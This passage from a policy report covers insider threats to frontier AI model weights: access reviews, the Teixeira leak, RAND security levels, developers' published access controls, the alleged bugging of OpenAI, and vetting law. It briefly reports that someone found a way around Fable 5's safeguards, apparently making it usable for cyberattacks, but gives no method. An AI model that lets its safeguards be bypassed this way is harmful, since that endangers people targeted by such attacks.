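Agents can also give permissions to other agents, which makes it harder to remove the right access when someone leaves. *ResidualAuth* (2026) compares two cases in which a second agent can export data. In one, it got this permission only from a first agent. In the other, the organisation also gave it the permission directly. If the organisation withdraws the first agent's rights, the second agent should lose its access in the first case but keep it in the other. A list of current permissions would be the same in both cases, so the organisation also needs a record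 of who granted each permission.

### Why reviewers approve almost everything

Software can compare names and dates, but it can't determine whether an engineer still needs access to the weights. Managers usually decide this in an access review, where they go through their staff's permissions and keep or revoke each one.

Access reviewers revoke very few permissions. *Digital Nudges for Access Reviews* (Baumer, Reittinger and colleagues, 2024) cites a real case, from *Monitoring Access Reviews by Crowd Labelling* (Groll, Kern and colleagues, 2021), in which reviewers revoked 1.2% of the permissions they examined. Baumer and colleagues also asked ten access management specialists what share of permissions in medium and large organisations is excessive, and their estimates averaged 22.8%.

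If both figures applied to a company with 1,000 permissions, 228 would be excessive and the review would remove 12. Even if all 12 removals were correct, about 95% of the excessive permissions would remain. This is only a rough indication, because the figures come from different organisations and one is an estimate by ten specialists. But a 1.2% removal rate would be adequate only if that estimate were far too high.

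Managers have understandable reasons for approving permissions. In a large organisation, hundreds of reviewers may have to get through more than 100,000 permissions, many with names they don't understand. A manager who wrongly revokes one stops a colleague from working and is clearly to blame, whereas if he wrongly keeps one, probably nobody notices, and he shares the blame with everyone who approved it before him. One specialist told Baumer and colleagues that when reviewers were required to write a note for each permission, one of them typed question marks in every box.

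Baumer and colleagues then tested whether changing the preselected answer would help. They asked 102 participants, mostly students with some IT background, to review 160 permissions from an invented marketing department, and gave them a document explaining what each team did. Half of the permissions were excessive. One group started with every permission marked for approval, another with every permission marked for removal, and a third with nothing marked.

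| Preselected answer | Average number revoked (80 was correct) | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Approve | 66 | 19 minutes |
| None | 68 | 26 minutes |
| Remove | 77 | 21 minutes |

Preselecting removal led people to revoke more permissions, but some of the extra ones were legitimate, and the groups did not differ significantly in accuracy. The averages across all participants imply that they left about 19 of the 80 excessive permissions in place. A real review would probably do worse, because these reviewers had the information they needed, only half an hour of work, and no risk of annoying a colleague. Two of the researchers work for the company that sells the review software used in the experiment, but their main result gives little support to preselection, and they have published the data.

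Better reviews seem to depend on asking people fewer and clearer questions. The specialists favoured grouping related decisions so that, for example, a manager could end all of a former team member's access at once. Baumer and colleagues suggest preselecting removal only for sensitive permissions, such as access to servers, and preselecting approval for harmless ones. They also suggest having a second person check reviews that were finished suspiciously fast. In their experiment, the six people who took six minutes or less were much less accurate than average, although across the whole group, people who took longer did not make better decisions.

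Few enough people have access to model weights that the security team can discuss each person's access with their manager. The team can ask, "She last opened the weights in March. What will she need them for this quarter?" instead of asking the manager to approve a code name. It can also test the review by adding a few dummy accounts that obviously should not have access, since a manager who approves all of them has not read the list.

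ISACA's *Rethinking User Access Certifications*, published by a professional association for IT auditors, argues that access reviews are more likely to be worthwhile where people grant and remove access by hand. Where software does it, a review may not be worth the effort. If a company's gate already ends access automatically, managers' time is better spent reviewing the administrators, contractors and emergency exceptions that the gate does not cover.

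### Jack Teixeira

An account can match every list and still give its owner access he shouldn't have. Jack Teixeira, a junior computer specialist at an Air National Guard base in Massachusetts, posted classified information on the chat platform Discord from about February 2022. FBI agents arrested him in April 2023. He pleaded guilty, and in 2024 a judge sentenced him to 15 years in prison. The Air Force Inspector General's *Unauthorized Disclosure of National Security Information* (2023) describes what his unit knew before the arrest.

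Comparing accounts with clearances would have found nothing wrong with Teixeira's access to JWICS, the network that carries Top Secret and compartmented intelligence. Adjudicators had found him eligible for information at that level in June 2021, and he had an account because he helped maintain his unit's computers.

But his account also let him read the intelligence on the network, which he did not need to do to maintain it. Some colleagues believed that a clearance and an account entitled a person to look at anything on JWICS. The unit added to the confusion by encouraging its IT specialists to attend weekly intelligence briefings so that they would understand why their work mattered. His colleagues noticed his interest in the intelligence four times.

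- In July or August 2022, someone saw him viewing intelligence on Top Secret websites. His supervisor heard about it, but nobody made a written record.
- On 15 September, a colleague saw him viewing intelligence again and writing on a sticky note. He was told to shred the note, but nobody checked what it said or whether he had shredded it. His supervisor and a colleague wrote a memo, and he received an order to stop looking at material he had no need to know.
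- On 25 October, he asked very detailed questions at a briefing and tried to answer others with information he should not have had. This led to a second memo and another order to stop.
- On 30 January 2023, a colleague saw him viewing intelligence once more. His supervisor learned of it, and someone wrote a third memo.

Security officials received a report only after the fourth incident. It greatly understated the problem and left out the memos, and they did not investigate further. The Air Force Inspector General concluded that three people knew they had a duty to report Teixeira and intentionally did not. Some members of the unit feared that security officials might "overreact". An earlier report might have stopped the leaks several months sooner. CBS News reports in *Air Force watchdog finds alleged Pentagon leaker Jack Teixeira's unit "failed" to take action* that the Air National Guard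 took action against 15 people and that Teixeira's supervisors did not know he was posting classified material.

His supervisors misapplied need-to-know, though they did not get it entirely wrong. By September they had decided that he had no need to read intelligence, and they told him so. But they relied on him to obey, and he could still open the same pages the next day. The decision stayed unenforced because of a second failure of judgement, the choice not to tell security officials.

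During his vetting, investigators had also found some negative information about him, which adjudicators weighed before approving him. Units do not routinely receive such details, so his supervisors knew only that he had passed. The Air Force Inspector General thought they might have acted faster if they had known more. Continuous vetting would not have shown them what he was reading at work.

Inspectors heard from 199 people across the wing, the larger organisation that included his squadron, and 80% considered the wing's security training ineffective. The inspectors rated the wing's intelligence oversight programme "in compliance", even though many members of one of its groups had not completed the training.

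Supervision was weak at night, when Teixeira's three-person crew sometimes had the secure building to itself. Crew members could spend hours alone, and nothing monitored what they printed.

The administrators in the invented company are in a similar position. Their need should be recorded as "maintain the storage system", not as "access to the weights", and their permissions should let them maintain the system without reading the weights. If a manager decides that someone has no need to read the weights, an administrator should remove that person's read permission the same day.

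Colleagues may be the first to notice that something is wrong. RAND cites a Defense Department finding that people had noticed worrying behaviour before the arrest in almost 40% of cases that led to an employee's conviction for taking information. Colleagues also have to know whom to tell. In Teixeira's unit, some people mistakenly believed that telling a supervisor was enough.

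## What AI developers say they do and what outsiders can confirm

People outside an AI company can't inspect its access lists or vetting files. They depend on what the company publishes, what its staff tell journalists, and what comes out in court.

A company's statement about access is *promised* if the company has committed to doing something, often only once its models become more dangerous. It is *self-reported* if the company says it already does it, and *externally checked* if someone outside the company has tested it and explained how they tested it. A self-reported control may work well, but outsiders can't confirm that from the company's statement alone.

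### RAND's five levels

The 2024 RAND study provides a scale for comparing companies. It defines five security levels by the attackers a system could probably stop, and lists measures for each. Every level includes the measures of the levels below it. The main measures that apply to people are listed below.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | What it asks of people |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | Basic security training for new employees |
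| 2 | Professional hackers who make a moderate effort or have no particular target | Periodic compulsory training for everyone, drills to find people who ignore the rules, strict policies on remote work |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and insiders | An insider-threat programme, a way to report security risks, fewer people with access, approval by several people for sensitive actions |
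| 4 | Most standard operations by leading state hacking groups | A more advanced insider-threat programme, occasional integrity tests, vetting of investors and others with influence |
| 5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Protection equivalent to that for Top Secret and compartmented information, supervised access for everyone, personal protection for people who handle sensitive material |

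RAND's threat models don't include insiders until level 3, though RAND warns that they are one of the biggest risks to a system at level 2. A company could therefore do everything listed for level 2, including training all its staff every year, without claiming any protection against an engineer who decides to copy the weights.

The higher levels also include tests of whether the controls work. At level 3, a company hires an elite outside team, shows it the design and code of its systems, and has it attempt the kinds of theft an insider might try. A company that has the written policies for level 3 but has never run this test meets only part of the level's requirements. Level 4 includes repeated automated and manual attempts to extract the weights.

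RAND describes its security scale as neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime. The experts it consulted largely agreed about levels 1 and 2 but disagreed more about each higher level. Some thought the measures at level 3 would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. The overview of the levels also doesn't list employee background checks as a separate measure, so two companies could both claim level 3 and vet their staff very differently.

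RAND points out that extra spending against one kind of attack doesn't make up for a gap elsewhere. A developer with excellent network security but no insider-threat programme is still exposed to attacks by its own staff.

In July 2026, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues published a matching five-level scale for protecting algorithmic insights, the techniques and know-how that make AI systems better. They identify 44 ways to steal them, and the main defence they propose is to divide the information into compartments. The first two levels mostly extend ordinary company practice. The third adds formal classification of information and controls on insider risk. The top two could require isolated buildings, intensive vetting, and restrictions on travel, remote work and communication. Some of these measures might take years and need government support.

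A company can be at different levels on the scales for weight security and insight security. It might tightly restrict access to its weights while letting every engineer read how it trained them. Much of the public evidence about OpenAI concerns code and documents, so it is more useful for judging the security of insights than of weights.

### What five developers have published

Of the relevant controls, developers have been most specific about two-person control. In May 2025 Anthropic announced that it had applied its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections to a new model, Claude Opus 4. Anthropic's ASL scale is separate from RAND's scale. The company reported more than 100 security controls, including limits on how fast data can leave its network and a requirement that two people authorise access to the weights.

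OpenAI described a similar rule in a June 2024 article about its research computers. More than one person had to approve access to the storage that held its research weights. The software that managed permissions could also make them temporary.

The other three developers have described goals more than methods. The 2025 versions of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework recommend a security level, on RAND's scale, for each dangerous capability a model might acquire. For a model that could give significant help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, they recommend roughly level 2, which does not cover threats from insiders. Google may protect such a model better, but the framework does not commit it to doing so.

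Under its February 2025 framework, Meta would give only a core research team access to a model it judged high-risk. In August 2025, xAI said its security could stop a motivated attacker without state backing from stealing critical information about its models.

| Developer | Statement about access | Status | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Two people must authorise access to the weights (2025) | Self-reported | Whether any route avoids the second person |
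| OpenAI | Several people must approve access to stored research weights (2024) | Self-reported | Whether the rule covers copies used to serve customers |
| Google DeepMind | Security should match a RAND level for each dangerous capability (2025) | Promised | Which measures against insiders apply at level 2 |
| Meta | Only a core research team would have access to a high-risk model (2025) | Promised | How many people are in the team |
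| xAI | Security is enough to stop a motivated non-state thief (2025) | Self-reported | Whether the thief could be an employee |

Developers revise these documents often, so current versions may contain more or less than those in the table. None of the five statements includes a head count, a figure for completed vetting or training, or an outsider's test of whether one person acting alone could access the weights.

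There is less public evidence about vetting. In June 2024 the Financial Times reported that companies including Google and OpenAI had tightened the screening of staff and recruits because of concern about Chinese espionage. This is evidence that the companies took the threat seriously, but it doesn't show what they checked, or whether they checked people with access to weights more thoroughly than everyone else. The best public evidence on security training is still the press account of OpenAI's warnings about spies.

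OpenAI also accepts, in a passage of its Preparedness Framework quoted by Delaney and colleagues, that safeguards "need to be robust to both malicious actors (either internal or external)" and misaligned models. This is a sound aim, but outsiders can't tell from it how close the company has come to achieving it. Anthropic has been more explicit about what it has not achieved, and has drawn criticism for it.

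### The insiders Anthropic left out

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy specifies which attackers each of its safety levels must withstand. Earlier versions required ASL-3 to stop ordinary employees but not insiders working for a state. On 14 May 2025 the company amended the standard so that ASL-3 no longer had to stop "sophisticated insiders" either, meaning people who have lasting access to systems that process the weights, or who can request more access to them. Eight days later it announced that it had put the ASL-3 protections in place.

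Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, objected that Anthropic had quietly lowered the requirement just before having to meet it. He also doubted the company's claim that the change was minor. Anthropic had not defined "systems that process model weights" or disclosed how many employees could get access to them. He argued that the phrase might cover a large share of the staff if it included everyone who worked with the weights other than through a tightly restricted interface.

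Whether the change was minor depends on whether it is measured by the number of employees exempted or by their access to the weights. Suppose a company has 1,000 employees, of whom 60 can reach the systems that process the weights. Exempting those 60 leaves out only 6% of the staff, but they are the only employees who could take the weights without first breaking into something. In the notation used earlier, the exemption covers nearly everyone in A, the group whose vetting and training are supposed to protect the weights. The standard still covers the other 940, who would have to break in much as an outsider would, though from a better starting position.

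There is a reasonable case for Anthropic's exemption. People whose jobs involve handling the weights are much harder to stop than their colleagues, and the measures that might stop them slow down research. Two-person authorisation makes theft harder for them, even if the company doesn't claim that it would stop them. By publishing the exemption, Anthropic also gave outsiders useful information about where its protection ended.

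The objection about timing is harder to answer. If a company can relax a standard a week before announcing compliance with it, the announcement gives outsiders little assurance, even when the relaxed standard is sensible. The company could have kept the old standard and reported which part it had not yet met.

By February 2026 Anthropic had moved to version 3.0 of the policy. In a risk report that month, quoted by Delaney and colleagues, it said that sophisticated insiders "remain out of scope for ASL-3" because defending against them would require "security investments beyond what we've currently achieved". The company was admitting that it could not yet reliably stop these insiders, not claiming that they posed little danger.

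Delaney and colleagues' example of a "sophisticated" insider is someone who works with a foreign intelligence service. Under the 2025 definition, an engineer who acts alone, with no special training or help, could also count if she had the right access. Outsiders may therefore think the exemption covers a handful of professional spies when it covers everyone who works closely with the weights. Anthropic could settle this by publishing the number of employees it covers.

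### The recording device at OpenAI

On 30 September 2026, OpenAI's security staff found a thumb-sized recorder wrapped in toilet paper behind a television in an executive conference room in San Francisco. The company used the room for leadership meetings and briefings with government officials, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Here’s what we know about the man who allegedly bugged an OpenAI* (2026). Federal agents arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, an OpenAI engineer and Saudi citizen, on 9 October.

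Prosecutors charged Alfozan with using a device to intercept oral communications, which carries a maximum of five years in prison. The charge does not concern the theft of model weights. The National's *OpenAI employee and Saudi suspect ‘came to the US with a dream’* (2026) reports that he had worked on OpenAI's product team since July 2025 and that the company fired him on the day of his arrest. His lawyer, William Pernik, told the newspaper the allegations "appear wholly out of character for him". Pernik stressed that prosecutors had not accused Alfozan of stealing trade secrets or working as a foreign agent, and objected to the attention given to his client's birthplace.

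Prosecutors alleged in a court filing that Alfozan was in frequent contact with a member of the Saudi royal family, who had tried several times to recruit him for an AI project, according to The Straits Times' *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case*. They said that he might have wanted to help his own business prospects, a foreign government, or both, and that more serious charges might follow. He had bought a one-way ticket to Riyadh for 12 October. His lawyer responded that he also had a US citizenship interview in November.

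Prosecutors had told the court they were "not aware of any" evidence of espionage, theft of trade secrets or work for a foreign government, according to The Times of Israel's *US judge orders release of Saudi engineer suspected of bugging OpenAI HQ*. But at a hearing on 24 November, a prosecutor said investigators had found 540 recordings on one of Alfozan's devices, dozens of them from meetings at OpenAI, and trade-secret material on his computer. Both statements can be true, because an engineer may have confidential material on a computer without having stolen it. Another of Alfozan's lawyers, David Rizk, expected most or all of the government's concerns to "prove illusory".

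The judge ordered Alfozan's release on a $1 million bond. The next day, prosecutors asked the court to revoke his release, and KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy* reported that a judge would hear the request on 3 December. Alfozan has pleaded not guilty. His trial is due to begin on 20 January 2027, though the defence plans to ask for a delay.

OpenAI said in October that it had "no indications" that the employee had inappropriately accessed or copied model weights, source code or customer data. If his account could reach the weights, that assurance depends on logs that would have recorded any copying. If not, OpenAI could have made the stronger statement that he was never able to read them. The company may have good reasons not to discuss this during a criminal case, but outsiders can't tell whether he had access to the weights.

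Alfozan is also accused of using an AI tool meant for OpenAI employees to look up which executives were likely to attend meetings with Saudi ministers. A product engineer would rarely need to know this. A search tool that can read documents from across the company in effect lets its users read all of them, unless it checks each user's permissions before answering.

If the allegations are true, Alfozan is another insider whom a hiring check would probably have passed. He had studied at MIT and Berkeley and interned at well-known technology companies, and the recorder appeared about 14 months after he joined. OpenAI's staff found it and, with the help of AI, identified a suspect, which is the evidence that the company's controls worked. But if dozens of the recordings are of company meetings, as the prosecutor said, the staff did not find the recorder quickly.

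### What employees told Reuters

After the arrest, Reuters reported on OpenAI's earlier security problems in an article that The Indian Express carried in November 2026. Its main sources were five people familiar with the matter, who said that staff had been warning OpenAI's leaders and board about security since before ChatGPT launched in late 2022, and that some came to believe management cared more about keeping pace with competitors.

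Their main complaint was that too many employees could see too much. OpenAI stored most of its code in one shared repository, so anyone with access could see the technical details of many projects, including sensitive ones unrelated to their work. An intruder might once have struggled to find anything useful in such a large and complicated repository, but an AI agent can now search it for them. The company had also kept much of its research documentation on Slack and the code-hosting service GitHub.

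OpenAI replied that it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate repositories with strict access controls. It said the shared repository does not contain all of its code, critical details of its models, or the model weights. OpenAI and one of the five sources also said the company has since restricted access to sensitive work.

Unnamed sources may have grievances, and they may be describing how things were when they left. But OpenAI's reply supports part of their account, since access must have been wider before the company restricted it. The security firm Hacktron AI also said that three of its researchers broke into the ChatGPT accounts of several OpenAI employees in July 2026 and reached internal systems, including the shared repository. OpenAI thanked the researchers and said it had taken steps to reduce the risk of similar attacks. The break-in is the closest this evidence comes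 to an external check, and it supports the complaint that the code was too easy to reach.

None of this shows that too many people could reach the weights. OpenAI's statement that it stores them outside its code repository is plausible, partly because a repository is an awkward place for such large files. But storing the weights elsewhere does not by itself limit who can reach them. If a shared repository contains the program that loads the weights onto the company's servers, an engineer who can change that program without anyone else's approval could use it to reach them. OpenAI may well have prevented this. To confirm it, an assessor would have to find the programs that can read the weights and check who can change each one.

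Three people also told Reuters that OpenAI had not regularly reviewed the security of its internal tools, including the isolated environments in which researchers test new models. Employees often modified these tools, and the changes were not always checked for security problems. The company says it now reviews the tools regularly. In August 2026 it moved a quarter of its production engineers to security work, according to one of the sources. If the source is right, that is a large commitment, but outsiders can't tell from it what the engineers have fixed.

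Other developers besides OpenAI have had such problems. In January 2026 a jury convicted a former Google employee of stealing thousands of pages of confidential information about the company's AI technology. In late October the security firm Cathedral Systems claimed to have broken into Anthropic's systems and reached Slack channels where employees discussed sensitive details of models. Anthropic described the data as business contact information and basic account records. The two companies' accounts differ considerably, and outsiders cannot tell which is more accurate. Reuters does not report that anyone took weights in any of these incidents.

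On 2 November OpenAI announced that Cathedral's researchers would use OpenAI's models to challenge its defences, alongside its own security teams. This could produce better evidence than anything in the table of company statements, because Cathedral's researchers come from outside and will be trying to get in. So far OpenAI has only promised the testing, and its value to outsiders will depend on whether OpenAI publishes what the testers attempted, what they reached and what it fixed afterwards. Even a successful defence wouldn't show that the people with legitimate access had passed their vetting or finished their training.

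### What a useful disclosure would contain

In their 2026 proposal for reports on internal AI use, Delaney and colleagues ask developers to assess insiders by their means, motive and opportunity. Means are a person's skills and resources, and any help the company's own models could give. Evidence about motive includes the vetting results and security violations described earlier. Opportunity covers access, and evidence about it is the most useful for checking a claim about weights.

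Under the proposal, a company would report the approximate number of employees and contractors with each kind of access. People who can only send questions to a model would be counted separately from those who can retrain it or read its weights. The count should include people with access to the weights of retired models that are still highly capable, because a thief may find an old model nearly as useful as a new one, and the company may be guarding it less carefully.

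Developers would also count the people who can use versions of a model with weaker safety filters. These people could do serious harm without copying anything, since the model may help with requests that the public version refuses. Developers would report their rules for granting access, the approvals needed for sensitive operations, how they monitor internal use, and any breaches. They would also report whether staff learn to recognise manipulation and coercion, and whether staff who think a spy has targeted them can report it in confidence.

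Anthropic used its Mythos Preview model internally for at least six weeks before announcing it in April 2026. During that time, the model's weights were already worth stealing, but most outsiders didn't know they existed. A report that comes out only when a model goes on sale would miss this period, so Delaney and colleagues want a new report whenever a developer starts using a substantially more capable or riskier model internally.

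A report covering these items could still be vague. For example, "Access is limited to authorised staff with a business need" is true of almost any company with a password system. A more useful disclosure might read like the following invented example.

> On 1 March, 64 people could reach the weights of our five most capable models, counting every route that does not need another person's help. Another 11 accounts belonged to programs, each with a named owner among the 64. Of the 64 people, 61 met every condition for access. Two had overdue training and one contractor's vetting was incomplete. We suspended access for all three that day. Staff used emergency access four times in the quarter. An outside firm checked the original vetting and training records for all 64 people. It also requested access 12 times, each time with one condition missing. Our system refused 11 of the requests, and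 we have fixed the fault that let the other through.

This statement is about a hundred words long and contains no names, passwords or details of the monitoring. It includes a date and the company's counting method, and it separates what the company did from what an outsider checked. The admitted failures make it more believable and give readers something to follow up in the next report, which should show whether the same fault has returned.

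Delaney and colleagues recommend sending information about insider threats to regulators in a confidential annex, because a detailed account of the defences could help a thief plan around them. This reasoning is sensible for monitoring methods and known weaknesses, but less convincing for totals, such as the number of people with access. A foreign intelligence service would learn a little from knowing that 64 people have access, but far more from engineers' online profiles, where many list their employer and the systems they work on.

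Publishing totals would let outsiders compare companies and notice when a number rises sharply. But if a company reports that it investigated one person on a team of eight, colleagues may guess who it was, even if the investigation cleared her. The company could instead publish the number of people with access and give the figures on suspected individuals only to a regulator.

A company that counts honestly could also look worse than its competitors. In the earlier invented example, a developer that reported all 230 identities would seem careless compared with one that reported only the 188 matching its approved list, even if their systems were identical. The proposal aims for a common standard so that outsiders can compare companies, but they would also need a common rule for counting, including whether to count a cloud provider's staff.

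Delaney and colleagues acknowledge that their recommendations go beyond current industry practice, particularly on insiders. They also warn that a reporting system's value depends on regulators' ability to assess the reports. A regulator with no staff who can trace permissions would have to take the 64 in the example on trust. A capable regulator could ask for the list behind the number, choose a few accounts that are not on it, and ask the company to demonstrate that those accounts can't open the weights.

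## How classified networks and private AI developers differ

A US government agency and a private AI developer may both want to limit access to their secrets to vetted, trained people, but the law gives them different powers. An agency can search records that a company can't, have applicants prosecuted for lying, and reject them with little risk that a court will overturn the decision. A company has fewer ways to investigate applicants and owes them more legal duties.

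| | Classified network | Private AI developer |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides whom to trust | A government adjudicator, under published guidelines | The company, by its own standard |
| Which records the checker may search | Police, court and credit records, and the government's own security files | Records a vendor can lawfully get and report |
| Penalty for lying | Refusal, and up to five years in prison | Usually refusal or dismissal |
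| Whether a decision carries over | Other agencies are supposed to accept it | The next employer starts again |
| Who inspects | DCSA, inspectors general and GAO | Mostly the company itself, or a firm it hires |
| What happens to a person refused | Written reasons and an appeal inside the government, but hardly any review by courts | A copy of any vendor's report that counted against her, and often no other explanation |

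### Deciding whom to trust

Clearance adjudicators don't need the applicant's work. When a company vets its own recruits, the decision may fall to the people who would lose most from a refusal, such as a manager who badly needs the recruit for an AI training run. The recruit may also have a rival offer that soon expires. A company can reduce this pressure by giving the decision to a security team that the manager doesn't control, but the company still sets its own standard and can lower it without telling anyone.

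Government investigators can also consult files that are not for sale. If the FBI already suspects an applicant's former business partner of working for a foreign intelligence service, a clearance investigation has some chance of finding the connection, while a commercial background-check vendor has almost none.

Consumer law also governs the reports that vendors sell. The federal Fair Credit Reporting Act requires an employer to get an applicant's written permission before buying a report on her, and to give her a copy before using it to reject her. California, where most leading developers have their headquarters, has stricter rules for some reports, as Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* explains. For those reports, the employer must describe the nature and scope of the inquiry, and the applicant can ask for the result.

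Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, which works against economic espionage, told the Senate Judiciary Committee that California's rules can prevent companies from checking for foreign influence. An employer has good reason not to show a background report to an applicant it suspects of working for a foreign service, but an applicant whom the screening vendor has confused with somebody else needs that report to clear her name.

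### What a lie costs

Lying on the SF-86, the security clearance questionnaire, can be a crime under the general federal law on false statements. Prosecutors must show that the applicant knew the answer was false and that it could have influenced the clearance decision, but they don't have to show that it did any harm.

This gives some value even to answers that nobody can check at the time. Suppose an applicant denies having a paid arrangement with a foreign official, and investigators find the payments four years later. They may be unable to prove that he passed on secrets, but they can prove that he lied. An honest applicant with an awkward foreign friendship also has a reason to disclose it, because lying about it could harm her more than the friendship itself.

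Someone who lies to an AI developer usually risks only losing the job. Prosecutors have used fraud laws against people who helped North Korean workers get jobs under false names, but those were organised schemes. Prosecutors would probably be less interested in one engineer who left a foreign consultancy off his CV.

### Changing employers and facing inspectors

Agencies are supposed to accept each other's clearance decisions, although GAO could not establish how often they do. AI developers have no such system, so each one checks recruits from scratch. A former employer that fears a defamation claim may confirm only a recruit's job title and dates of employment, so an engineer fired for copying files to a personal drive could pass the next developer's check. A shared register would help, but it would need an appeal process because one company's mistake could end somebody's career.

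DCSA reviews security at cleared companies, while inspectors general and GAO examine the agencies. Without these inspections, outsiders might never have learned that the NSA had lost its count of privileged users. No outsider has a general right to count the people who can reach a private developer's weights.

CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that six companies that signed an AI accord with the Trump administration are to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 to monitor model safety. They also aim to have a board committee review their compliance by 31 January 2027. The milestones in the report do not include staff vetting.

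### Refusal and the courts

An agency that refuses a clearance normally gives written reasons, and the applicant can reply and appeal. A contractor's employee can ask for a hearing before a Pentagon administrative judge. But if the employee loses, the courts will rarely consider whether the denial was justified.

The main precedent is *Department of the Navy v. Egan*, a 1988 Supreme Court case. Thomas Egan was a labourer at a base in Washington State that serviced Trident submarines. His job required a clearance, which the Navy refused him because of a past drinking problem and his criminal convictions, including two he had not disclosed when he applied for the job. The Navy then dismissed him because he lacked the clearance.

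Egan appealed to the Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears federal employees' cases. The Court ruled five to three that the board could check whether the Navy had followed the required procedures, but not whether it had judged Egan correctly. It reasoned that nobody has a right to a clearance, and that the agency responsible for protecting a secret should predict who might betray it. Outside bodies can therefore do little to correct a mistaken refusal.

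A private employer can usually reject an applicant without giving a reason or a hearing. But if the applicant sues for discrimination, a court can examine the company's reasons in detail. A developer's private opinion that someone is a security risk doesn't get the protection that *Egan* gives the government's judgement about clearances.

### What a private employer may not do

The Employee Polygraph Protection Act of 1988 bars most private employers from giving lie-detector tests to applicants or staff. An employer investigating a specific loss, such as a theft, may ask an employee to take one if it has reasonable grounds to suspect them, but it can't dismiss them because of the result alone. Government agencies may test their own staff, and some may test contractors' staff too. This difference may matter little for security, since Aldrich Ames passed two polygraphs while spying.

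The legal limits on hiring by citizenship matter more. The Immigration and Nationality Act prohibits most employers from preferring one citizenship status over another in hiring. It protects citizens, most permanent residents, refugees and people with asylum. Engineers on temporary visas don't have this protection, but civil rights law generally protects them from discrimination over their national origin. An employer may require citizenship if a law, regulation, executive order or government contract demands it, as with a job that needs a clearance. A developer can't use this exception just because it has decided citizens are safer.

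General Motors broke these rules while trying to obey export law, according to the Justice Department. GM had to keep controlled technology from foreign persons who lacked a licence. The department said GM had combined its export check with its check for permission to work, and had made permanent residents show an unexpired foreign passport before they could start. GM didn't need the passport, because export rules treat permanent residents like citizens. In an April 2023 settlement, it agreed to pay $365,000 in civil penalties and separate the two checks.

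The case ended in a settlement, not a court ruling, but it shows how limited a developer's screening options are. A developer can ask whether a recruit would need an export licence, but it can't use export law to justify demanding extra papers from every immigrant. Asking everyone with access to the weights the same questions about foreign contacts would be legally safer. It would also be better security, because the spies Ames, Robert Hanssen and Ana Montes were all American citizens.

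### The problem of foreign staff

Security clearances are generally open only to US citizens. A non-citizen with a rare skill can occasionally get a limited access authorisation, but only up to Secret. If the government required a Top Secret clearance for access to model weights, developers would have to remove every non-citizen, including permanent residents, from work that involves the weights.

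No developer publishes how many of its staff could not get a clearance. Just Security cites an estimate by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre at Georgetown University, that roughly 70% of leading AI researchers in the United States in July 2023 were foreign-born or had studied abroad. This figure overstates the share who could not get a clearance, because many have become citizens and some always were. The think tank MacroPolo found that 38% of researchers who published at leading AI conferences in 2024 had taken their first degree in China, up from 29% five years earlier.

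Export law already gives employers a reason to ask who is foreign. Under the deemed-export rule, which Rozenshtein (2026) explains in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, showing controlled technology to a foreign person inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. A January 2025 rule would have controlled model weights in this way, but the Trump administration decided not to enforce it.

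### The licence requirement of June 2026

On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department told Anthropic by letter that it would need a licence before giving any foreign person anywhere in the world access to its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) confirmed that the order covered the company's foreign employees. Because Anthropic couldn't sort its customers by nationality at short notice, it switched off both models for everyone.

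The dispute arose because the government believed someone had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, not because of those employees' conduct. According to Rozenshtein, David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said the method could make the model work as a cyber weapon. Anthropic replied that the demonstration it had seen found only a few minor software flaws, which other public models could also find.

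On 26 June the Commerce Department sent a second letter exempting Anthropic's foreign staff, certain trusted partners and those partners' foreign staff from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. The letter did not mention exemptions for Fable 5, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm's analysis. The department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, so the requirement had applied to Anthropic's foreign staff for 14 days with Mythos 5 and 18 days with Fable 5.

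The order's legal basis was new. For years the Commerce Department had held that using software remotely, without receiving its code, was not an export, and Mayer Brown lists three advisory opinions in which it said so. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order. Rozenshtein argues that a control on the weights alone would have been easier to justify, since the weights are the technology itself. Customers never receive the weights, so such a control would mainly affect the developer's foreign employees, possibly including researchers it needed to fix the problem.

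The requirement was a crude way to protect weights because it ignored whether an employee had passed vetting, finished her training or needed the model for her work. It would also have missed some people it might seem to cover. The OpenAI engineer whom prosecutors accuse of hiding a recorder in a conference room is a Saudi citizen, but Mint's *AI national security threat* reports that he is also a lawful permanent resident. He would not have counted as a foreign person under the usual export definition.

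Just Security adds that the outcome applied only to these two models, so the government could send a similar letter about another model from any developer. It also cites The Information's report that officials had earlier considered barring foreign employees of American AI companies from the most advanced models. After the industry objected, they left the idea out of an executive order on AI that June.

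### The offer in Memorandum 11

A week before the first letter, President Trump had signed an order that treated developers' staff very differently. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon, the Energy Department and the intelligence agencies 120 days to form partnerships with "willing" companies to help secure the most advanced AI. The partnerships may include help with vetting staff, as well as shared threat intelligence and joint attempts to break into AI systems.

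The memorandum doesn't specify what help with vetting would involve. An agency might check a name against its files, investigate a person fully, or only advise a company on what to ask. The memorandum creates no right to a clearance and doesn't require any company to take part.

The 120 days ended on 3 October. Four days later, Senator Jim Banks of Indiana wrote to the defence secretary and the White House budget director asking for closer cooperation against insiders at AI companies. According to IANS's *US senator warns of China threat in military AI models*, he wanted the Pentagon to find out which assets the companies consider most sensitive, how they control employees' access, and what they would need to close any gaps. He accepted that the companies have their own security programmes but thought they couldn't deal with the threat alone.

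### Proposals to extend government vetting

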